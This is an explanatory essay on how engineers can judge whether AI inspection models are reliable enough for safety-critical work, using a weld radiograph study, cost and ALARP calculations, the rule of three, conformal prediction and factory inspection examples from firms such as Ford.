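The firm should send everything between the two limits to an inspector. The range is narrow for porosity because a repair costs only £150 more than a check.

These limits assume that the model's probabilities are correct. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, and that later researchers found his rule performed poorly when the estimates were substantially wrong. For one type of classifier, whose probabilities are usually too extreme but which tends to rank cases in the right order, Elkan recommends finding the threshold by experiment. For lack-of-penetration defects, the firm would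 need a great many test images to do this, because it would have to distinguish a 0.3% risk from a 0.5% risk.

Handing over more cases also has diminishing returns. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the first cases a system hands over remove the most errors, and each further reduction in the error rate requires handing over more cases.

### Three ways to read a weld

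Di Francesco and colleagues did not use a probability threshold. They compared three arrangements:

- In manual reading, an inspector reads every radiograph. The study assumes that inspectors make no mistakes.
- In automated reading, the firm repairs whatever the model reports as defective and passes the rest. If a repair crew finds a different defect from the one reported, the firm pays for both repairs.
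- In hybrid reading, an inspector also reads any radiograph that the model classifies as cracking or lack of penetration. The firm still acts directly on reports of porosity or no defect.

The researchers trained an image classifier and tested it on 246 radiographs:

| True condition | Model: sound | Model: cracking | Model: porosity | Model: lack of penetration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (77) | 72 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
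| Cracking (64) | 2 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| Porosity (45) | 7 | 0 | 37 | 1 |
| Lack of penetration (60) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The model was right about 231 of the 246 radiographs, or 94%. It missed 9 of the 169 defective welds and raised false alarms on 5 of the 77 sound ones. Seven of the nine missed welds had porosity, the cheapest defect to miss.

The researchers then combined these results with the prices to estimate the average cost per radiograph, including repairs and failures:

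| True condition | Manual | Automated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

Hybrid reading is cheapest for sound welds, because most never reach an inspector and inspectors catch some of the false alarms before repairs start. False reports of porosity go straight to repair and account for about £31 of the £44. Manual reading is cheapest for every type of defect.

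Nobody knows in advance which welds are sound, so the best choice depends on how many are. Suppose the three defects are equally common. A defective weld then costs an average of £1,850 with manual reading and £3,516 with hybrid reading, a difference of £1,666. On a sound weld, hybrid reading saves £306. If s is the share of sound welds, the two methods cost the same when:

306 × s = 1,666 × (1 − s)

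This gives s = 1,666 / 1,972, or about 84.5%, matching the study's figure. Hybrid reading is cheaper than manual reading only when s is above this value. If 95% of welds are sound, manual reading costs about £425 a weld and hybrid reading about £217. Automated reading is never the cheapest of the three with this mix of defects.

The study's porosity costs are about 12% higher than its inputs imply. Recalculating them gives £2,153 for automated reading and £2,032 for hybrid reading, which moves the threshold only slightly, to 83.8%.

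### The cost of a miss that never happened

The model identified all 60 welds with lack of penetration, but automated reading still costs £1,152 more than manual reading for that defect because of how the researchers estimated the model's error rates.

The model could still miss such a weld after reading 60 correctly, so the researchers used Bayesian statistics, which starts with an assumption about the error rates and updates it with the test results. They started with a uniform prior, which favours none of the four possible classifications. This has the same effect on the average as adding one imaginary weld for each classification. The total becomes 64 welds, one of which the model passes as sound, so the estimated chance of a miss is 1/64, or about 1.6%.

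At an average failure cost of £97,500, that chance adds about £1,523 to the cost of each weld with this defect. Without that added cost, automated reading would be cheaper than manual reading, because the firm would save the inspector's £350 and rarely repair the wrong defect. Manual reading is therefore cheaper here only because the calculation allows for an error that nobody has observed. The estimated chance of that error falls as the evidence grows, and about 270 readings without a miss would reverse the result.

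A less cautious prior than the uniform one would give a lower figure. But assuming a miss rate of zero would be worse, because it would treat a perfect record on 6 welds the same as one on 6,000.

Di Francesco and colleagues also made a saliency map, which shows the pixels that most influenced the model's result, for one radiograph that the model had correctly classified as lack of penetration. The map highlighted the dark line where weld metal was missing. They then altered the image in small steps until the model classified it as sound, and the changes were in the same dark area. This suggests that the model responded to the right feature in that image, but it doesn't provide a miss rate for the calculation.

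### Why hybrid reading leaves the misses in place

In the hybrid arrangement, the inspector sees only the welds that the model has flagged. The inspector removes many of the false alarms but catches none of the defects the model missed, because the firm passes unflagged welds without another look. The expected cost of failures is therefore the same as with automated reading. For welds with cracking or lack of penetration, hybrid reading costs more than automated reading, because the firm pays an inspector to confirm defects that the model has usually identified correctly.

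To catch the defects the model misses, an inspector would have to read the welds it has passed. If 95% of welds are sound, the model passes about 86% of all welds, and checking one of them would avoid an average loss of about £99. Each check costs £350, so checking them all is not justified.

A reject option could send the inspector the passed welds about which the model was least certain. This would help only if the model had given the defective welds it missed higher probabilities of being defective than most sound welds, because otherwise the inspector wouldn't see them. A confusion matrix can't show whether the model did this because it records only the final classifications.

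### When more testing is worth the money

A firm that is unsure of a model's error rates can pay for more tests. The value of information is the amount the firm can expect to save by deciding after it sees the results. If no plausible result would change the decision, the information has no value, however uncertain the error rates are.

For this reason, the study finds no expected benefit from more testing on sound welds, where hybrid reading would almost certainly remain the cheapest choice. The expected benefit is highest for lack of penetration. Manual reading is cheapest for this defect on present evidence, but automated reading would be cheaper if the model's true miss rate were below about 0.37%. Given the 60 correct readings, there is roughly a one in five chance that it is.

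The study estimates that perfect knowledge would be worth £5,107 for 100 welds with this defect, or about £51 each. Real tests leave some uncertainty, so they are worth less. The firm should decline any quote above £5,107 for further tests.

Even £5,107 looks too high as a limit on what to spend testing the model. With the failure cost fixed at its average, the limit calculated from the study's inputs is only about £33 a weld. The published figure appears to include the value of also learning how much a failure would cost, which the firm cannot find out by testing the model.

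Di Francesco and colleagues use this limit to decide when model risk is ALARP, which they take to be the point where further verification would cost more than it is worth. They want safety auditors to review the whole argument independently, including how the model's outputs lead to decisions and who is responsible for monitoring the model.

### How HSE's test is stricter

UK law can require a safety measure that costs more than its benefits are worth. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its staff, explains that a firm must adopt a measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The principle comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*.

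HSE has no formula for gross disproportion, but it describes rules of thumb from a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. For risks to workers, costs can be up to 3 times the benefits. For risks to the public, the factor is 2 when the risk is low and 10 when it is high.

These factors don't directly apply to the £5,107, because it doesn't measure a gain in safety. The study assumes that inspectors catch every defect, so more testing could save money only by showing that the firm can do without the inspectors. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* treats such savings as a reduction in costs, separate from safety benefits.

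Applying the factors to the choice between manual and hybrid reading makes more sense. Suppose again that 95% of welds are sound and the three defects are equally common. Manual reading costs about £300 more per weld in inspection and repairs and avoids about £88 in expected failure costs, so the extra cost is 3.4 times the benefit. If the whole failure cost represents harm to people, hybrid reading is just about defensible where the risk is to workers, but not where members of the public face a high risk.

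The share of welds that must be sound to justify hybrid reading rises accordingly, from about 84% in a simple cost comparison to about 94% with a factor of 3 and about 98% with a factor of 10. A firm that adopted hybrid reading when 90% of its welds were sound would save money but could still fail the legal test.

The calculation would also not be sufficient on its own, because HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the sole argument that a risk is ALARP, or as a reason to abandon established good practice. Where manual reading is good practice, a firm would have to show that its alternative was at least as effective.

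### How far the answer depends on the assumptions

The assumption that inspectors never make mistakes favours manual reading. Di Francesco and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic and say they chose it to set the hardest standard for the model. If inspectors missed 3% of each type of defect, the average cost of a defective weld under manual reading would rise by about £1,500, almost exactly cancelling its cost advantage over automated reading. At higher miss rates, automated reading would be cheaper on average for both sound and defective welds. The method can include real inspectors' error rates, so a firm should measure those along with the model's.

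The study also counts the cost of a failure for every missed defect, although some flawed welds may last as long as the structure. If only one missed defect in ten caused a failure, automated reading would beat manual reading for sound welds and for all three defects. A firm could therefore get the opposite answer from the same model by changing one input that has nothing to do with AI. It needs evidence from structural engineers of how often each kind of flaw leads to failure.

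Elkan points out that costs don't have to be in money, so a firm that objects to pricing injury and death could use another scale, but it would still have to compare the harm with the cost of inspection. HSE's checklist values a prevented death at £1,336,800 in 2003 prices. That is more than five times the £240,000 average for a major failure in the weld study, so the study's prices are too low for welds whose failure would probably kill someone. At HSE's value for one death, the threshold for checking a possible lack of penetration falls from 0.37% to about 0.03%.

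Averaging also puts a low monetary value on preventing rare disasters. HSE's checklist gives the example of a chemical plant explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340 others. The chance is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Eliminating the risk is worth only £9,283 on average over that time. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000, which is still small compared with the harm of 20 deaths.

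HSE deals with this partly by requiring firms to vary uncertain inputs, some of which may be wrong by a factor of three or more. Tripling the failure cost in the weld study, for example, raises the threshold for hybrid reading to about 94% sound welds. HSE also rules out using cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk, so a firm has to decide whether the risk is tolerable before it compares costs.

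Defect rates are another source of error, because defects are far more common in weld image collections than on a normal production line. The radiographs came from RIAWELC, a public collection. *Advancing Welding Defect Detection in Maritime Operations via Adapt-WeldNet* (2025) also used RIAWELC, and only about a quarter of its training images showed sound welds. A model trained on such a mixture can greatly overestimate the chance that a weld from a good factory is defective.

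Elkan's formula for correcting the probabilities amounts to multiplying the odds of a defect by the new odds in the population and dividing by the old ones. If the model gives a weld a 10% chance of being defective and only 5% of the factory's welds are defective, the corrected figure is about 0.2%. The correction can also raise the probability. If a welding robot develops a fault and the defect rate rises from 1% to 10%, a weld that previously had a 0.3% chance of being defective now has a 3.2% chance. If the suspected defect is lack of penetration, the firm should no longer pass such welds without a check.

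The formula works only if sound and defective welds look as they did in training. A different X-ray machine or type of steel could change their appearance. *Deep convolutional neural network for weld defect classification in radiographic images* reports that one model was 98.75% accurate on RIAWELC but 90.3% on another collection, GDXray. A firm that took its error rates from RIAWELC would have underestimated its model risk on GDXray.

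Di Francesco and colleagues therefore call for continued monitoring and a fresh assessment when conditions change or someone retrains the model. A sudden increase in flagged welds would alert the firm to more defects of a kind the model can detect. If the model started missing defects because the images had changed, the number of flags might not rise. To find those misses, inspectors would have to keep reading radiographs from a sample of the welds the model passes.

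## Showing that an error rate is low enough

In the weld study, replacing the inspector with the model for lack-of-penetration defects could save money if the model missed fewer than about 0.37% of them. The model got all 60 of its readings right, but 60 readings are too few to show a miss rate that low. A firm needs more test cases to claim a lower error rate, and no firm could run enough to claim the lowest rates.

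### The rule of three

Suppose a model misses each defective weld with probability p, whatever happened with the others. The chance that it catches n defective welds in a row is (1 − p)^n. A long perfect run is unlikely if p is high, so it is evidence that p is low. For 95% confidence, the tester finds the value of p at which a perfect run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n × p is about 3 and:

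p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 60 correct readings, the miss rate could still be 5%. Showing that it is below 0.37% would take about 810 readings without a miss.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without a failure | Time at 1,000 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 7 hours |
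| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 30 days |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 8,200 years |

If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so supporting a claimed error rate of 1 in 100 takes about 470 trials.

Only trials where the error could occur count. Misses can occur only on defective welds, so a factory needs 30,000 defective welds to support a claimed miss rate of 1 in 10,000. If 1% of its welds are defective, it would have to make about 3 million. Inspection engineers usually report the probability of detection, which is one minus the miss rate. The trials also have to be independent. Suzuki's 700 answers from a language model came from 70 prompts, so they count as at most 70 trials of its accuracy.

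### Failure rates for safety functions

IEC 61508, the general standard for the safety of electronic systems, does set numerical failure rates for its safety integrity levels (SILs). Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives the bands for dangerous failures:

| | Failures per demand | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
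| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

According to Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, the first column is for functions that have to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and the second is for functions that act more often. For a system in continuous use, HSE accepts no claim of a rate below one dangerous failure in a billion hours.

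These bands apply to functions in operation. The standard's publisher, the IEC (2022), defines functional safety as the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. An LLM that drafts shutdown software does its work before the software goes into operation, so it has no failure rate per demand or per hour. If it writes correct code 99.95% of the time, its error rate of 5 in 10,000 does not qualify as SIL 3, even though the number falls within that band. Standards use tool qualification for design tools instead.

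Even for functions in operation, the rule of three soon becomes impractical. Showing that a shutdown function meets the upper limit of SIL 4 takes about 30,000 simulated demands, which may be feasible. For a function in continuous use, it takes 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, while another says that such high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

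### The limits of testing

Two papers from 1993 set out the classic argument that testing alone cannot show ultra-high reliability. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. On average, such a system runs for 10 billion hours before it fails. Seeing a single failure would take about 1.1 million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

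Fixing faults as they appear is too slow to reach the target. In one program the researchers examined, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that if a program has run for T hours without failing, and the observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is T / (T + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. An observer would have to see a billion hours without failure before the chance of a billion more reached 50%.

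Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at a rate of one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the chance that at least one of them fails is higher.

Butler and Finelli found one theoretical exception, for systems that receive few inputs and are quick to test. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. They ruled out this exception for flight controls, which handle at least ten inputs a second. An AI design tool seems closer to the exception, because an LLM that drafts one hazard analysis a day could draft thousands in a trial. But as Butler and Finelli point out, someone also has to check whether each answer is right. Checking a hazard analysis could take an expert days.

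Neither paper is about AI, but the argument applies to anything engineers can judge only by its outputs. Bloomfield and Rushby say that machine learning can currently be judged only this way, and that the available tests give very low confidence.

Numbers can still be useful. Ashmore (2014), writing from a UK defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where it is possible, a firm that only follows a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

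### Adding earlier evidence

An engineering team usually knows something about a tool before testing it, and Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge as a prior. But a prior assigns a probability to every possible error rate. Few engineers could honestly supply all of those probabilities, and an optimistic guess would make the result optimistic too.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less, because the team states only the prior beliefs it can defend. The method then finds the worst result that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced the approach.

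Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a weld model misses no more than 1 defect in 10,000, and assume nothing about the remaining 10%. Before any tests, the worst case for that 10% is that the model misses every defect, which makes the expected miss rate about 10%. If the model then catches 1,000 defects in a row, the results rule out that case. The worst case for the 10% becomes a model that misses about 1 in 880, because it would have had a fair chance of passing the test. The worst-case expected miss rate is then about 1 in 7,200. With the uniform prior used in the weld study, the same results would give an expected miss rate of about 1 in 1,000.

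Further perfect results can never bring the figure below 1 in 10,000, because the engineers claimed nothing better than that.

Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives worst cases of this general kind, and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends the approach to tests that may not be independent. The mathematics is sound, but the answer depends on whether the initial 90% is justified. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a strong prior needs a scientific basis, and they doubt that a good development method provides one. If a method has succeeded on all of n projects and nothing else is known, the chance of success on the next is (n + 1) / (n + 2). For a firm whose last ten inspection models all met their targets, the chance that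 the next one won't is therefore 1 in 12.

### Redundancy and narrower tasks

Another approach is to combine several imperfect systems. Butler and Finelli describe three versions of a program that vote on each output, so the system fails only if at least two are wrong at once. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, the voting system fails about three times in a trillion runs.

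That figure is so small because it assumes that failures are independent, and experiments contradict this assumption. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

One reason is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two weld models each miss 1% of clear defects and 46% of faint ones, and a fifth of defects are faint. Each model misses 10% of defects overall. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same defect 1% of the time. But even if neither model influences the other, both miss it 4.2% of the time, because faint defects are hard for both. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that a diverse second system probably makes a product much safer, but does less to increase confidence in how safe it is.

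Narrowing the task is more promising. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies study, contrasts safety engineers, who restrict where a system operates, with machine learning researchers, who want a model that works everywhere. A weld model might handle only one type of joint, in one steel, photographed by one machine, so that its test set has far fewer conditions to cover. Something still has to recognise when a weld falls outside those limits, and the National Academies warn that a learned component doing this will also make errors.

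A firm can also relax the target for the AI by accounting for the rest of the process. If it can accept one undetected defect in 100,000 welds and only 1% of welds are defective, the model may miss 1 defect in 1,000. Showing that the model meets this target requires testing it on about 3,000 defective welds.

### How confident to be

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between how safe a system is and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. A single accuracy figure blurs the two. Someone who is 95% confident should expect to be wrong one time in twenty. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the confidence required, like the acceptable failure rate, varies by orders of magnitude between everyday and critical systems.

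Under the rule of three, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence changes the 3 to 6.9, so the firm needs only 2.3 times as many trials. More trials of the same kind reduce the chance that the test results were lucky, but they don't address the possibility that the test cases were unrepresentative or their labels wrong.

In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) state that testing is not enough and that engineers also need to know how a system works, how it fails and why it has the properties that safety requires. Since nobody knows this for learned components, they recommend treating these components as untrusted and checking them from outside.

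### Test cases unlike production

An error rate can change a lot when the data change. The weld classifier's error rate was 1.25% on the first image collection and 9.7% on the second, nearly eight times as high. A rule-of-three limit from the first collection would not have been valid for the second.

Distribution shift is the usual term for a mismatch between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. The National Academies describe several causes. Training data may leave out some working conditions, or come from simulations because real examples of rare events are hard to collect. A factory that trains a model on artificial cracks has the second problem. Cases that were rare in training may also become common in use, as when a hospital adopts a medical imaging system trained on a different mix of patients.

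A model can score well on a test without having the skill the test is meant to measure. The National Academies cite a program for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. It would have scored well on test photographs with the same snow. A weld inspection model could similarly learn to recognise the markings on radiographs from a workshop with many defects. To find such shortcuts, engineers can alter irrelevant details, such as backgrounds, and check whether the model's answers change.

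### Errors in the reference labels

A test compares the model's answers with reference labels, which usually come from people. Suppose 1,000 welds are cracked and the inspector who labels them overlooks 50. The model misses 60, including 40 of the 50 that the inspector overlooks. The test counts only the 950 labelled cracks. The model misses 20 of these, so its measured miss rate is 2.1%, although its true rate is 6%. The test also counts the 10 cracks that only the model finds as false alarms.

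Labelling more welds in the same way would make the 2.1% figure more precise, but it would not correct for cracks the inspector overlooked. A second inspector would help if the two overlook different cracks. To confirm the lowest error rates, a factory may have to cut some welds open and check them for cracks.

### Averages and worst cases

According to Frueh, Thomas Dietterich, another member of the National Academies committee, said that machine learning researchers have generally focused on average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. Pappas said that machine learning researchers may be happy with 95% or 97% accuracy, but in safety-critical systems "we'd like errors of 10⁻⁹".

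The gap comes partly from how models learn. According to the National Academies, training achieves a low overall error rate by accepting worse performance on rare cases to do better on common ones. If one type of crack makes up 2% of defects, missing half of these cracks adds only one percentage point to the model's overall miss rate.

The weld study has a milder example. The model missed 5% of defective welds overall, but 16% of those with porosity. Missing porosity happened to cause the smallest loss of any defect. If the miss rates for porosity and lack of penetration had been swapped, the overall rate would have been about the same, but the expected losses would have been far higher.

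The National Academies recommend dividing the working conditions into scenarios, setting a separate accuracy target for each, and having an independent team collect the test data. The rule of three then applies to each scenario separately. Showing an error rate below 1 in 100 takes about 300 trials for one scenario and about 6,000 for 20, and there may not be 300 examples of a rare defect to test.

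### After an update

Test results apply only to the version tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much less reliable the program may become. Engineers regain confidence by running the new version for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the change. Retraining a model can alter its behaviour on any input, not just the cases that prompted it, so Dietterich calls for revalidation after retraining.

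A supplier can also change a model without telling its customers, as Suzuki's results for Gemini 3.8 Flash suggest.

A firm can still use some of the evidence about the old version if it runs both versions on the same cases. The new miss rate cannot exceed the old one plus the share of defects on which the answer changes. Suppose the old version caught 30,000 defects without a miss, and the new version gives the same answers as the old one on a fresh sample of 3,000 defects. With 95% confidence for each limit, the old miss rate is below 0.01% and the answer changes on fewer than 0.1% of defects. The new miss rate is therefore below 0.11%, with at least 90% confidence. That may be low enough for many tasks, but the limit is 11 times as high as the original one.

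### Conformal prediction

A firm can have the model give several possible answers when it is unsure, instead of demonstrating one error rate for every answer. Conformal prediction does this by returning a set of labels that is guaranteed to contain the true label with a probability the firm chooses, such as 95%.

Suppose a firm knows the true condition of 199 welds that it did not use to train the model. It runs the model on each weld and scores the result as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label, so a high score means the model did badly. The firm sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 190th, say 0.85, as its limit. The set for each new weld then includes every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

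One new weld gets 96% for sound, so its set contains only "sound" and the firm passes it. Another gets 72% for sound, 21% for porosity, 5% for cracking and 2% for lack of penetration. Its set contains "sound" and "porosity", so an inspector examines the weld.

If the new weld comes from the same source as the other 199, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 200 places in the order, so the chance that it falls in the first 190 is 190/200, or 95%. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model will produce larger sets and send more welds to the inspector.

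However, the 95% is an average over all welds. Suppose 95% of welds are sound, 4% have porosity and 1% are cracked. The sets might include the true label for 97% of the sound welds, 62% of those with porosity and 37% of the cracked ones. Across all welds that averages 95%, so the guarantee holds, yet "cracking" is missing from the set for 63% of cracked welds.

To get a guarantee for cracks, the firm has to set a separate limit using only cracked welds. If the 190th-lowest score among 199 cracked welds is 0.98, the set must include "cracking" whenever the model gives it a probability of at least 2%. The set for the second weld above would now include "cracking". Since the firm passes a weld only when its set contains just "sound", it would pass no more than 5% of cracked welds on average, but inspectors would have to check more sound welds.

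The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration samples. For any one sample of 199 welds, the true figure will usually be between 92% and 98%. The guarantee fails if production changes. The National Academies say that calibrating a model's uncertainty takes comparatively little data, but that the data must closely match the model's inputs in use.

A stricter guarantee requires a larger sample of cracked welds, at least 19 for 95% and at least 999 for 99.9%. A factory that finds ten cracked welds a year would need about a century to collect 999.

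## Finding and sorting defects on the production line

Factory inspection is the usual example of engineering work that can tolerate AI errors. A production line makes thousands of nearly identical parts, so a firm can count the errors, and a false alarm often leads only to a second inspection. But the errors are tolerable only if the second inspection is reliable and a missed defect would do little harm.

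### From camera to audit

A typical line inspects parts in two stages. First, a camera, X-ray machine or laser scanner records each part, and a model scores how likely the part is to be defective. The factory rejects every part that scores above a threshold. A miss is usually far worse than a false alarm, so the factory sets the threshold low and rejects many good parts. In the second stage, a person re-inspects the rejects and returns the good ones to the line. Quality staff also audit a sample of the parts the model accepted, because nobody else checks those.

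WardsAuto (2026) describes how Ford inspects vehicles in its North American factories using iPhones and inspection software from IBM. A workstation beside the line identifies the vehicle and its options. The phone photographs a part, such as an electrical connector, and a model on the phone returns a pass or a fail. If the connector is loose, an operator pushes it in and a second employee clears the vehicle. If the alarm is false, the operator only has to glance at the connector. Ford's product manager for the system said that a loose connector takes one second to fix on the spot but can take several hours to repair if nobody notices it until the end of the line.

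False alarms cost more where a flag stops production. NPR's *Made in America* (2026) describes a GE Appliances oven and cooktop factory in Georgia where a camera that spots the wrong gasket shuts down that part of the line and sets off loud music.

The acceptable false alarm rate also depends on how many checks each product goes through. If a car passes 100 cameras, each with a 2% false alarm rate, and the alarms are independent, about 87% of good cars will set off at least one. Keeping that to 1% would require each camera to raise no more than about one false alarm in 10,000 checks.

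### A million parts, 500 of them defective

Suppose a factory makes a million parts, of which 500 are defective. The model misses 1% of the defective parts and rejects 2% of the good ones. Re-inspectors then release every good part among the rejects, but also 20% of the defective ones. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Defective parts (500) | Good parts (999,500) |
|---|---|---|
| Model accepts | 5 | 979,510 |
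| Model rejects, re-inspector releases | 99 | 19,990 |
| Model rejects, re-inspector confirms | 396 | 0 |

Of the 104 defective parts that leave the factory, 5 escape because of the model's errors and 99 because a person overruled a correct rejection. The weld study in the section on costs could not show this effect because it assumed that inspectors never make mistakes.

A better model would barely help. The table below shows what happens to the number of escapes if the factory changes one thing at a time:

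| Change | Missed by the model | Released by re-inspectors | Total escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 99 | 104 |
| Model misses 0.1% instead of 1% | 0.5 | 99.9 | about 100 |
| Re-inspectors release 10% of true defects instead of 20% | 5 | 49.5 | about 55 |
| Two re-inspectors must both agree to a release | 5 | 19.8 | about 25 |
| Factory scraps every reject | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The fourth row assumes that the two re-inspectors make independent mistakes, so the true figure would probably be higher than 25. Scrapping every reject is the safest option, but the factory would throw away 40 good parts for each defective one, which may be sensible for washers but too expensive for engine blocks.

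### How often human inspectors are wrong

Human inspectors commonly have error rates of 20% to 30%, according to a summary in *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014) of research going back to the 1950s. Judi See of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, had reviewed that research in *Visual inspection* (2012). Inspectors miss defects more often than they reject good parts. No defect is caught by every inspector, and the same person's performance varies over time.

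*The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* traces the 20% to 30% figure to a 1975 publication and gives a best case of about one error in 1,000, mainly for very simple accept-or-reject tasks. Engineers who write inspection procedures often assume that inspectors will be 100% accurate.

An average can also hide a type of defect that inspectors nearly always get wrong. In an experiment described by See, inspectors from US nuclear weapons sites examined 100 small foil tabs, used in safety-critical components, for tears, creases and other faults. The inspectors did this kind of work routinely and trained to 90% accuracy before they started. In the preliminary results, accuracy still ranged from about 10% for some types of defect to about 90% for others.

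Hiring better inspectors is difficult. Ann Speed, who contributed to See and colleagues' work, studied more than 1,000 airport baggage screeners and found large differences between individuals. But none of her team's tests, including those of general intelligence, eyesight and mental rotation, explained more than 4% of the variation in accuracy.

These error rates come mostly from people who had to search for defects as well as judge them. A re-inspector with an AI flag has an easier search, especially if the system marks the suspect spot. See and colleagues describe search as the part of inspection least likely to go well, so a flag could bring the error rate below 20%. But only about 1 in 41 rejects in the million-part example is defective, and a re-inspector who has just released 40 good parts in a row may well release the next one even if it is defective.

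This makes it risky to lower the model's threshold further. Suppose a lower threshold cuts the model's misses from 5 to 1 but raises the false alarm rate from 2% to 5%. The re-inspectors would have to examine about 50,500 rejects instead of 20,500, and only 1 in 101 would be defective. At one minute per part, the average for the foil tabs, their work would grow from about 340 hours to about 840.

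If the re-inspectors' error rate rises from 20% to just 20.6%, they release enough extra defects to cancel out the four more that the model catches. According to See and colleagues, the defect rate and the pace of work affect inspectors, and time pressure reduces the quality of inspection. An increase that small is therefore plausible, and a more sensitive model could result in more defects leaving the factory.

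Combining people and machines can still beat either alone. Colin Drury, another contributor, cites a 1993 study that found it typically did. An earlier study of jet engine bearings found neither unaided people nor full automation effective.

Drury also describes plants that expect only one defect per million parts, where human detection is no longer effective. With a 2% false alarm rate, re-inspectors would have to sort through 20,000 rejects to find one bad part. Such plants monitor the process instead, so if the average diameter of a machined hole starts to drift, engineers can correct the machine before it makes a defective part.

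### Auditing what the line lets through

Auditing a random sample of accepted parts is a weak way to find the model's misses. In the million-part example, the model accepts about 980,000 parts, of which 5 are defective. An audit of 1,000 of them has about a 1 in 200 chance of including a defective part. If the camera failed completely and passed all 500 defective parts, the same audit would still miss them all about 60% of the time.

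Seeding is a more efficient test. Quality staff put parts with known defects onto the line and count how many the model catches. If the model caught all 300 of 300 seeded defects, the rule of three would put its miss rate below about 1%, as long as the seeded defects resemble the real ones.

The parts that re-inspectors release are also worth auditing, because defects are nearly a thousand times as common among them as among the parts the model accepted. Of these roughly 20,000 parts, 99 are defective, so a second look at 1,000 of them should find about five defective ones.

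Ford now takes engines apart every day to look for faults, up from about once every three months, according to Guessing Headlights' *Ford Is Tearing Down Engines Every Day*. A monitoring system helps choose the engines, which should find more faults per engine than random selection would. To estimate how many faulty engines it ships, Ford would also need to take apart some randomly chosen ones.

### What factories report

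Public figures from working factories mostly cover what the cameras caught, and they come from companies that sell or use the systems. Ford told WardsAuto that its phone-based system had performed 150 million inspections and flagged 400,000 quality issues that a human worker may have missed. If the 400,000 includes every flag, the false alarm rate is low, at most about 0.27%. If Ford counted only confirmed problems, the rate could be higher. The miss rate can't be calculated in either case, because nobody knows how many faults were present in the 150 million inspections.

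In an article about its factory in Hangzhou, China, Ford (2026) reports that its inspection system is 99.9% accurate. The system had inspected 840,000 components there and caught nearly 100 potential defects. If it were wrong about 0.1% of those components, it would have made about 840 errors, more than eight for every potential defect it caught. And if there were only about 100 defects to find, a system that passed every component would have been right 99.99% of the time. The article doesn't give separate miss and false alarm rates or explain how Ford measured accuracy.

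It reports that engineers can train a new model in 3.5 hours from 15 to 30 sample images. Adding an inspection therefore takes little time or data, but so few images can't show many of the ways a part might be defective.

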